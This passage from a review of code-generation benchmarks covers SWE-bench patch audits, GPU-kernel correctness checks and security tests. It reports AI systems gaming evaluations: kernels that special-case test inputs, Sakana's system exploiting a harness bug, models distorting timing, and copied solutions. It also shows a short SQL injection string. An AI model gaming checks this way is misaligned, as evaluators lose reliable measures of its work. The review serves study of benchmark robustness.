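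| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 51.8% | 42.7% |

Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the original tests but above it on the stronger ones. The paper's headline reductions of up to 28.9% are relative to the original scores, so they look larger than the percentage-point drops in the table. GPT-4, for example, lost 12.2 points, or about 14% of its original score. All of these models are now obsolete.

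Liu and colleagues also wrote their own solution to every task, compared it with HumanEval's, and found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled an unusual input such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten is a date validator that rejects 31 December because it is missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed this error. If the researchers had kept that reference, they would have marked correct programs as wrong on the new inputs.

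### Patches for real projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI agent can fix real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent reads the issue and the code and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the pull request (a developer's proposed code change) that originally resolved the issue. The agent's patch must pass the tests that failed on the old code without breaking those that already passed. The developer's patch is the reference, but the benchmark doesn't compare the agent's patch with it directly. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for unclear issues and unfair tests.

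In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to find where to add new tests in each project and to write them. They ran the tests on the human patch and every accepted patch, and two of the researchers examined the differences by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test had gaps in both x and y, while the new one had gaps only in x, which caused an IBM agent's patch to stop with an error.

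The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 accepted patches for those tasks, and new tests showed that 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The SWE-bench harness had also hidden wrong patches because its parser misread test results that ran over two lines in the printed log. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A better parser exposed 79 wrong patches, a few of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the new tests and the better parser changed the rank of 11 of the 45 systems, but the top system's score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

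Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-tested 877 accepted patches from three systems, starting with the projects' existing tests. SWE-bench ran only the test files changed in the original pull request. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human patch passed.

They then built PatchDiff, which looks for a test that separates an agent's patch from the human one:

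1. It runs the project's tests and traces which functions lead to code that either patch changed. From those that the tests call directly, it selects up to ten.
2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and requests ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair them so that they pass with the human patch.
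4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), close to the 28.4% that Kachroo and colleagues found for their own set of model-written fixes.

### Wrong patches and merely different ones

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

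One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, trying to create an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The human patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures because of an attached "canvas" object. The agent's patch left the canvas out and set it to None when the figure was loaded, while the human patch kept it available after loading. The issue asked only for saving to work, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

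The researchers estimated from this sample that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the systems' scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). That estimate counts the 51 undecided patches as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, deal with undecided cases by making the task description the authority. They assume that each task satisfies

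behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the task requires ⊆ behaviour of the reference

A patch that differs from the reference on behaviour the task requires is wrong, even if the benchmark's tests don't check that behaviour. If the task leaves the behaviour open, the human developer just made a different choice. In TestJack, one AI agent lists the requirements in the description and writes tests for those the patch might violate. It keeps a test only if the reference passes and the patch fails. A second agent then decides whether the description asks for the tested behaviour, and it is not allowed to use the reference to infer requirements.

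One task was to add stepped slices to a scripting language, so that a[::-1] means the list a in reverse order. If a is [10, 20, 30], the assignment a[::-1] = a should produce [30, 20, 10]. One accepted patch copied the values one at a time within the same list, so it would overwrite the 30 with 10 before reading the 30 and produce [10, 20, 10]. The benchmark's tests didn't catch this because they only assigned values from a separate list.

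In another task, the user could enter an output format and a file name separated by a colon. The description didn't make clear what should happen if the file name also contained a colon. The reference handled this case and many patches did not, but Yao and colleagues blamed the description and didn't count the patches as wrong.

An audit using TestJack found that 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 accepted patches from recent models on five benchmarks violated the task's requirements. Counting these patches as failures lowered the success rate over all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. The audit rejected 7.6% of accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. These figures depend on how a model interprets each task description. They also exclude violations of any requirement that the reference fails to meet, because TestJack discards tests that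 the reference fails.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a much higher rate for SWE-bench Verified. Their system generates tests for code near the human patch that the existing tests don't reach. It also has a model write plausible but faulty patches and adds tests that reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%) from 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

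The two audits covered different systems, which may explain some of the gap between 7.6% and 19.8%. Some of the SWE-ABS tests may also have been too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, notes that the SWE-ABS researchers inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found 53 tasks with tests tied to details of the human patch. They revised or removed those tests, but any they missed would reject correct patches.

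### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers can judge a patch on more than its test results. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human patches, so METR scaled the agents' results to make a 68% merge rate count as 100%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests.

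The maintainers rejected half the patches, far above any estimate of the share of wrong patches on this benchmark, because they also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. An execution-based check can't detect those two problems. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

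### Tests that reject correct patches

The tests in a pull request check one developer's solution, and they can fail another solution that works equally well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. By that count, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are seriously flawed.

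In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The developer's solution added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name fails before any test runs.

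In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, a SymPy developer had fixed three bugs in one pull request, but the benchmark's description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Tests that require details missing from the task description favour a model that has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced it in version 4.1. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the human-written patches.

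METR found little sign of over-strict tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small, though, and OpenAI had chosen its tasks because a model often failed them, and such tasks are the most likely to have unfair tests. A patch can also be wrong even when the task's tests are too strict.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Investigator agents and a researcher confirmed problems in 200 of the 731 tasks, and a separate group of engineers found problems in 249. The engineers judged that the main problem was tests that check too little in 9.4% of all tasks, compared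 with 4.1% in the agent review. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

Others have tried to repair the benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an edition that revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired some faulty tasks and dropped others, which left 642 tasks.

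Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

A benchmark's designers can also test the grader before release. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks on which the reference solution must score 1 and the unchanged code must score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other patches that the grader must classify correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate attempts to fool it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar rule to SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. To show that tests are too strict, an auditor must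 produce an alternative fix and run it to confirm that the tests reject it, though a model still decides whether the fix is reasonable. The researchers tried to repair tasks mainly by adding the missing requirement to the description without revealing the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks.

### Tests and votes without a reference

All of these audits checked the new tests against a human-written solution. Without one, a mistake that a model makes in both a program and its tests goes undetected. A mistake in the tests alone can make a correct program fail, which is why Yao and colleagues decided against tests based only on the description.

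Accepting the most common answer among many programs from one model helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose each program is right with probability 60%, independently of the others, and all wrong programs give the same answer. A majority of 101 programs is then right about 98% of the time. If each program is right with probability 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. For a set of tasks split equally between these two kinds, voting makes the model more consistent on each task but leaves average accuracy at 50%, the same as for a single program.

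How much voting helps therefore depends on how often programs share a mistake. Liu and colleagues' results give one measure of this. They tried to replace their hundreds of tests per task with a few well-chosen ones, added to HumanEval's original tests. In one version, they kept just enough tests to detect every wrong program written by models other than GPT-4.

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
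|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus enough to match the full set's branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus enough to kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus enough to detect the other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, chosen from other models' failures, account for 9.7 of the 12.2 points GPT-4 lost. GPT-4 was much stronger than most of those models, but it mostly failed on the same tests, just as the human programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same inputs. Programs that fail the same test may still give different wrong answers, so a vote on their outputs could expose some of these faults.

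In an example from SWE-ABS, 25 accepted patches shared the same fault. They addressed a Django issue about how the framework passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human patch converts the password to text first. The 25 patches left out the conversion, so they would fail if someone had set a number as the password. The developers' test did not expose the fault because it used only the password "secret". Comparing the 25 patches with one another would not have revealed it either, because they all lacked the conversion.

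Yao and colleagues used such repetition to save money. They audited randomly selected patches in full, then ran each test that exposed a fault on every other patch for the same task. On three benchmarks, they found 72.4% of the violations at 15.4% of the cost of auditing every patch separately.

### Passing without doing the task

Models sometimes satisfy tests without doing the task, for example by storing the expected answers or weakening an assertion. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than a baseline. When it wasn't, the model's code truncated the compressed data to one byte shorter than the baseline. The tests passed because they checked only the length, but the result was no longer a valid compressed file. Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of the accepted patches, and these include both cases like this and ordinary oversights.

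Stronger tests can't detect a copied solution, though they can catch a corrupted file. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copy of the human patch behaves exactly like the reference on every input, so detecting the copying requires examining how the agent produced the patch.

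## Audits of GPU kernels, where inputs and tolerance decide the verdict

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. When a language model writes a kernel, the reference is usually the same operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's kernel should give the same results in less time.

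*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set 250 such tasks and became the standard benchmark. The harness runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs with allclose, a PyTorch function that accepts small differences. The tolerance was originally 0.01, and later versions use 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keep 0.01 for 16-bit ones. The harness then times each kernel that passes and divides PyTorch's running time by the kernel's to get the speedup. A kernel that passes without doing the work can get a very high score because it takes less time.

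### Two false passes

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and that this kernel passed with a recorded speedup of 374 times. Multiplying the test inputs by −1 exposes the fault, because the correct output is then zero everywhere.

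More random inputs from the same range would not have exposed the shortcut, and neither would inputs of other sizes. The kernel is correct on every input in that range, and it took the shortcut only for a table of exactly 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, the size used in the test. It ran a proper ReLU on any other size.

The second false pass comes from the comparator. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In KernelBench's softmax problem each row has 393,216 columns, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. For a reference value r and a candidate value c, allclose checks that

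|r − c| ≤ atol + rtol × |c|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. KernelBench sets both to the same number. If the candidate returns zero everywhere, c is 0 and the last term disappears:

|r| ≤ atol

0.0000025 ≤ 0.01

The correct values are about 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance, so a table of zeros passes, and it also passes at a tolerance of 0.0001. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked the first 60 problems and found that zeros pass on four of them at a tolerance of 0.01 and on two at 0.0001.

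Two faulty softmax kernels had passed in the researchers' own experiments. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its values were about 384 times too large, but at about 0.001 they were still within 0.01 of the right answer. The researchers treated its 1.74-fold speedup as their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup.

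They investigated the second kernel because its speed was physically impossible. A softmax of this size has to read 1.6 billion numbers and write as many, about 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. This takes about four milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, the rate the researchers consider achievable on their GPU. A real 283-fold speedup would therefore mean that PyTorch took more than a second.

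### Stronger tests and a fairer baseline

For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on the 250 problems, with five attempts per problem, and counted the fastest correct kernel. They ran every kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel had to match PyTorch within 0.001 on all four sets of inputs.

They first dropped three problems whose reference always returns zero, whatever the input. In one, the reference subtracts the average of a single number from that number. GPT-5.5's kernels for these problems just returned zeros, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. These kernels would pass any comparison with the reference, because zero was the correct answer.

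On 29 problems (11.6%), at least one model's kernel passed with the original inputs and failed with the altered ones. Both the altered inputs and a change to the timing affected six more problems (2.4%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the 11.6% to shortcuts that exploit the input distribution, but some of the failures look like ordinary numerical mistakes. One kernel calculated variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. When the two are nearly equal, the subtraction leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 when they were three times larger.

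GPT-5.5 had the best average speedup, but its score fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Much of the fall came from a change in the timing baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode, TF32, that multiplies matrices much faster by keeping fewer digits. The original benchmark timed PyTorch with this mode off, so a kernel could look fast just by switching it on. Zhang and colleagues switched it on for PyTorch too. They report the effect of each change separately for two groups of problems.

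| GPT-5.5's kernels | Original speedup | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (stronger tests) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 |

For chains of operations, the baseline accounts for nearly all of the fall. For single operations, the stronger tests lowered the average by 15%, and the baseline lowered it by a further 23%. A few false passes can account for much of that 15%. The averages are geometric means, so a single 374-fold result among 100 problems raises the average by about 6%.

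The new tests still let some faulty kernels through. Zhang and colleagues had two models review the code of 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six, and the researchers judged four of these to be shortcuts. One kernel calculated an average loss over a table of a billion numbers but matched each number with the wrong target, using its row instead of its column. With random data, the resulting average is almost the same as the correct one, even if the data is rescaled.

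Another of the four seems harmless. It calculated a running product, stopped once the product reached zero, and filled the rest of the row with zeros. Zero times any finite number is zero, so this is correct unless an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row.

### Kernels optimised against the check

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced that its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Hackster*'s article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and it could exploit other weaknesses in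 the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its evaluation harness and promised a revised paper.

In the same month, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described removing or changing low-quality KernelBench tasks and replacing the timing method. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a later revision by the benchmark's own developers, which added more varied random inputs, changed the problem sizes and gave guidance on ruling out physically impossible speedups. Sakana's researchers published their own benchmark, robust-kbench, with stricter tests.

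As with generated SQL, the check can also provide the reward for training a model. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave a kernel no reward if it failed the check. If it passed, they used

reward = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed scores σ(0.2), or 0.55, and one that is twice as fast scores 0.77. The ReLU shortcut, at 374 times the baseline's speed, would score almost 1. To keep such shortcuts from scoring well, Tehrani and colleagues also analyse the code automatically and have a model look for cheating.

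Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, also trained a model with speed as the reward. Their model learned to distort the timing, which produced a measured 18-fold speedup with no real change in performance. They tested kernels on 1,000 random inputs because they judged five insufficient. But training selects kernels by their test results, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to the selected kernels.

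Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, counted how often this kind of cheating happened when Nvidia's AI agents optimised 235 kernels from recent AI models. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

- 259 did the calculation at a lower precision than the task specified and converted the result back.
- 67 stored a correct result and returned it again later instead of recalculating it.
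- Most of the other 263 interfered with the measurement of running time.

Fresh inputs on every run expose stored results, and tighter tolerances expose low precision. Comparing outputs can't expose false timings, because the outputs may still be correct. Lin and colleagues therefore run each submission in isolation, look for tampering and have a model review the code. The 589 cases are only those that these defences caught.

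Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. The choice of tolerance therefore partly determines which submissions count as cheating.

### Why correct kernels give different results

Requiring exact equality would have rejected both softmax kernels, but it would also reject many correct ones. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 32-bit floats can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. Starting from 16,777,216 and adding 1 twice gives 16,777,216, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218, which is correct.

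GPUs are fast because thousands of threads work at once, each adding up part of a list. A good kernel may therefore add numbers in a different order from PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues estimate the resulting error from the relative spacing of 32-bit numbers, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the square root of the number of additions. For a million numbers this gives

1.2 × 10⁻⁷ × √1,000,000 ≈ 0.00012

Several such operations in a row can raise the error to about 0.0006, so they chose a tolerance of 0.001 and consider 0.0001 too strict. At 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the stricter tolerance mainly removed problems with long sums, on which its kernels tended to be slow, not because the kernels had become faster.

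Even a tolerance of 0.0001 lets many suspect kernels through. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes stricter tests of 2,638 kernels. KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 of them, but 1,487 of those failed the stricter tests. Of these, 958 failed a test that uses no tolerance. With the tolerance at 0.0001, KernelBench still accepted 1,263 kernels that failed the stricter tests. One of the failing kernels returned an invalid value when its input contained the number 1,000,000, which is a serious fault only if the kernel might receive numbers that large.

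### Which faults the tolerance hides

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used mutation testing to evaluate the check. They made small changes to correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and kept 7,384 faulty versions, each with an input known to expose the fault. They then ran KernelBench's original check on these, using five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01.

| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
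|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus in place of plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties resolved differently | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The last few numbers skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | A result stored in 16 bits | 78.6% |
| All | | 16.9% |

The check missed most precision faults because their errors fell within the tolerance. It missed many boundary faults because the standard input sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code that handles leftover numbers never ran.

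Du and colleagues also measured the effect of each of KernelBench-Verified's two changes to the correctness check. The extra inputs raised the share of faults caught by 4.0 percentage points, and tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it by another 4.5. The second gain applies only to the original check, since later versions of KernelBench already use a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

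More extreme inputs expose more faults but can also cause false alarms. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 large numbers, half of them positive and half negative. The tolerance depends on the total, which may be close to zero, but the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers added, so a correct kernel can fail. Du and colleagues saw correct kernels fail this way once they multiplied such inputs by more than 300. Their reconstruction of a published fuzzing method, which used a very wide range of magnitudes, rejected correct kernels 107 times.

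Choosing inputs carefully worked better than adding more random ones. Two inputs per problem, usually one random and one aimed at a particular weakness, caught 98.0% of the planted faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. They caught 94.8% of the faults that had not been used to choose them. The planted faults may not be typical of the mistakes models make. A model wrote 60 kernels as a trial, but only three were wrong, which is too few to tell whether the planted faults are typical.

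### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance should depend on the size of the correct output. Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the total error by the total size of the reference output:

‖c − r‖ / ‖r‖ < 0.02

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. If the candidate returns zeros, the ratio is exactly 1 and the kernel fails, however small the correct values are. For the softmax in chunks, the ratio is about 383.

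This ratio could hide one badly wrong number among a billion, so Agarwal and colleagues also limit the largest single error to 5% of the largest correct value. Judging each number by its own relative error would be too strict, because any rounding error gives an infinite relative error when the correct value is exactly zero. Some operations can also be checked without a reference. For example, each row of a softmax must add up to 1, and checking this sum alone would have caught both of their faulty kernels.

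The tolerance should also depend on the number format. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are one step of about 0.8% apart, so a relative tolerance of 1% allows an error of little more than one step. For 32-bit numbers, the same tolerance allows about 84,000 steps. *KernelBenchX* (2026) therefore sets tolerances by data type. It also tests each kernel on inputs in which one number in a thousand is 50 times larger than normal.

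Several researchers set the tolerance by measuring the errors that occur in practice and adding a margin. Lin and colleagues run each reference repeatedly on random inputs and multiply the absolute tolerance it needs by 1.25. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) takes the error that 95% of test cases stay below and multiplies it by 1.5. The 95% cutoff keeps one unusual case from loosening the limit for the others.

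Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, objects that a tolerance copied from one implementation's measured error is circular. A less accurate implementation then fails by definition, even if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Veit would derive the limit from the number format, the operation's sensitivity to rounding and the accuracy that users need. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) presents a tool that automates part of this. The tester supplies the reference program and a plan that states where a kernel may round and to which format. The tool calculates how far a correct result may differ from the reference, whatever the order of the additions. This should leave much less room for an unauthorised switch to 16 bits than one tolerance for all kernels does.

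A good tolerance doesn't help if the reference is unreliable. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems where PyTorch's 32-bit result differs from its more precise 64-bit result by more than the benchmark allows, in one case by as much as 0.74. On these problems, a kernel could fail because it is more accurate than the reference.

A mistake in the harness can also look like a numerical error in the kernel. Agarwal and colleagues measured errors of 140% in three correct convolution kernels. They had not reset the random number generator before building each version, so the reference and the candidate had different random weights.

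### Kernels that work for only one size

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the input sizes fixed, because testing other sizes would penalise kernels specialised for one size. For example, one of GPT-5.5's kernels always loops over 64 channels, the number in the benchmark problem. Knowing the number in advance lets the compiler write out every step of the loop and keep intermediate results in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. Human programmers specialise kernels in the same way.

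But a fixed size can also hide an unintended bug. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a softmax kernel that processes each row in blocks and fills unused places with 0 instead of minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. Suppose a block has four places and the row is 0, 0, 0. The correct answer is 1/3 for each number, but the extra 0 adds e⁰ = 1 to the total, so the kernel returns 1/4. The bug appears at a width of 3 but not at 256, which fills every block. Sarkar planted this bug and eight others by hand, so the experiment shows that a check at one size can miss them, but not how often models make them.

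Whether a kernel may specialise therefore depends on which sizes its callers will use. SOL-ExecBench usually tests about 16 sizes per problem, taken from the range that real models need. A kernel should also refuse any size it can't handle. Veit's example specification for an attention kernel requires it to work at three stated widths and report an error at any other. GPT-5.5's 64-channel kernel would fail that standard because it ignores any channels beyond 64 and returns a wrong answer without warning. At 64 channels, however, it does the full calculation whatever the values are, while the ReLU shortcut was wrong even at the one size it was written for.

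## Measurements of security, speed and other properties that outputs do not show

An execution-based equivalence check can compare only the behavior it records. If it records only return values, two programs can match on every test and still differ in running time, log output and the ways an attacker can exploit them.

Suppose a function looks up a shop's customers by surname. The reference sends the database a fixed query, `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and passes the surname separately. The candidate builds its query by joining strings, so the surname becomes part of the SQL.

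| Surname entered | Reference returns | Candidate returns |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Customers called Smith | Customers called Smith |
| O'Brien | Customers called O'Brien | An SQL error |
| x' OR '1'='1 | No rows | Every customer |

The last input changes the candidate's condition to `name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row. This attack is called *SQL injection*. Comparing rows would expose the fault if the tester tried either of the last two surnames.

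Other faults stay hidden whatever the input, because the harness doesn't record the property that differs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django's password check. If an account has no usable password, the secure version does a dummy calculation so that the refusal takes the usual time. An AI agent's version returned immediately. Both versions refuse the login, but the agent's lets an attacker work out which usernames exist by timing the refusals.

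### Working programs that an attacker can exploit

A program that rejects every request is hard to attack but useless, so recent benchmarks test the same program for function and security. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 web applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. For one application, a calculator, the functional test sends 3 + 4 - 2 and expects 5. One attack sends a line of code to see whether the server runs it, and another sends 10**10**10, a number so large that calculating it could tie up the server. Expert-written attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed their functional tests.

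Later benchmarks apply the method to other material. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) adds 40 web applications, which a model wrote along with their tests and attacks. SusVibes, by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 features from real Python projects. A human developer originally wrote each feature with a security hole, which the project later fixed. The agent writes the feature again, and tests from the fix check its security. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CASE-Bench, which removes vulnerable code from 51 projects and has a model rewrite it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks. The newest SusVibes scores come from runs by the security company Endor Labs, described in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

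| Benchmark | Model | Passed functional tests | Also passed security tests | Share of working programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.7% | 36% | 56% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| CASE-Bench | Six models combined | 58.4% | 14.2% | 76% |
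| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |

These rates don't apply to code in general, because the benchmarks' designers chose tasks where security is easy to get wrong. In each of the seven model families that de Moura and colleagues followed, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. All of the newest flagships still wrote some programs that worked but were insecure, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, at 13%. Results on large projects can be much worse. *RealSec-bench* (2026) reports that no model's code was both correct and secure on more than 6% of the tasks.

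Endor Labs dropped tasks whose security tests demanded details that nobody could guess, and it didn't count solutions that an agent had remembered or looked up. Not counting those solutions lowered Claude Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). The two sets of SusVibes scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

The harness tests whether a program is exploitable by attacking it in an isolated container and looking for an effect that the testers defined in advance. Von Arx and colleagues plant a random string in a file that the program should keep private, then try to retrieve the string. In CASE-Bench, the effect may be an action the user isn't permitted to take, or a report from a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds checks to a program to detect memory errors as it runs.

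One CASE-Bench task is to read the dimensions of a GIF image. GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed every functional test but divided by zero when a GIF had a width of zero. The project's other image readers reject such files. When the prompt included one of those readers, the model copied its check, and the code was secure in every run.

A successful attack proves that a program has a vulnerability, but a program that resists the attack may still be insecure, just as programs with matching outputs may not be equivalent. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the attack for each of 40 tasks, and these broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. Von Arx and colleagues attacked BaxBench programs with their own exploits and found more than twice as many insecure programs as the benchmark's expert-written exploits had. Their exploits also missed 164 programs that the experts' had caught,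 mostly because they didn't test for passwords stored as plain text.

The reference may itself be insecure. The original, vulnerable version of every SusVibes feature passes the functional tests, so a team that used it as the reference would be checking that a translation kept the vulnerability.

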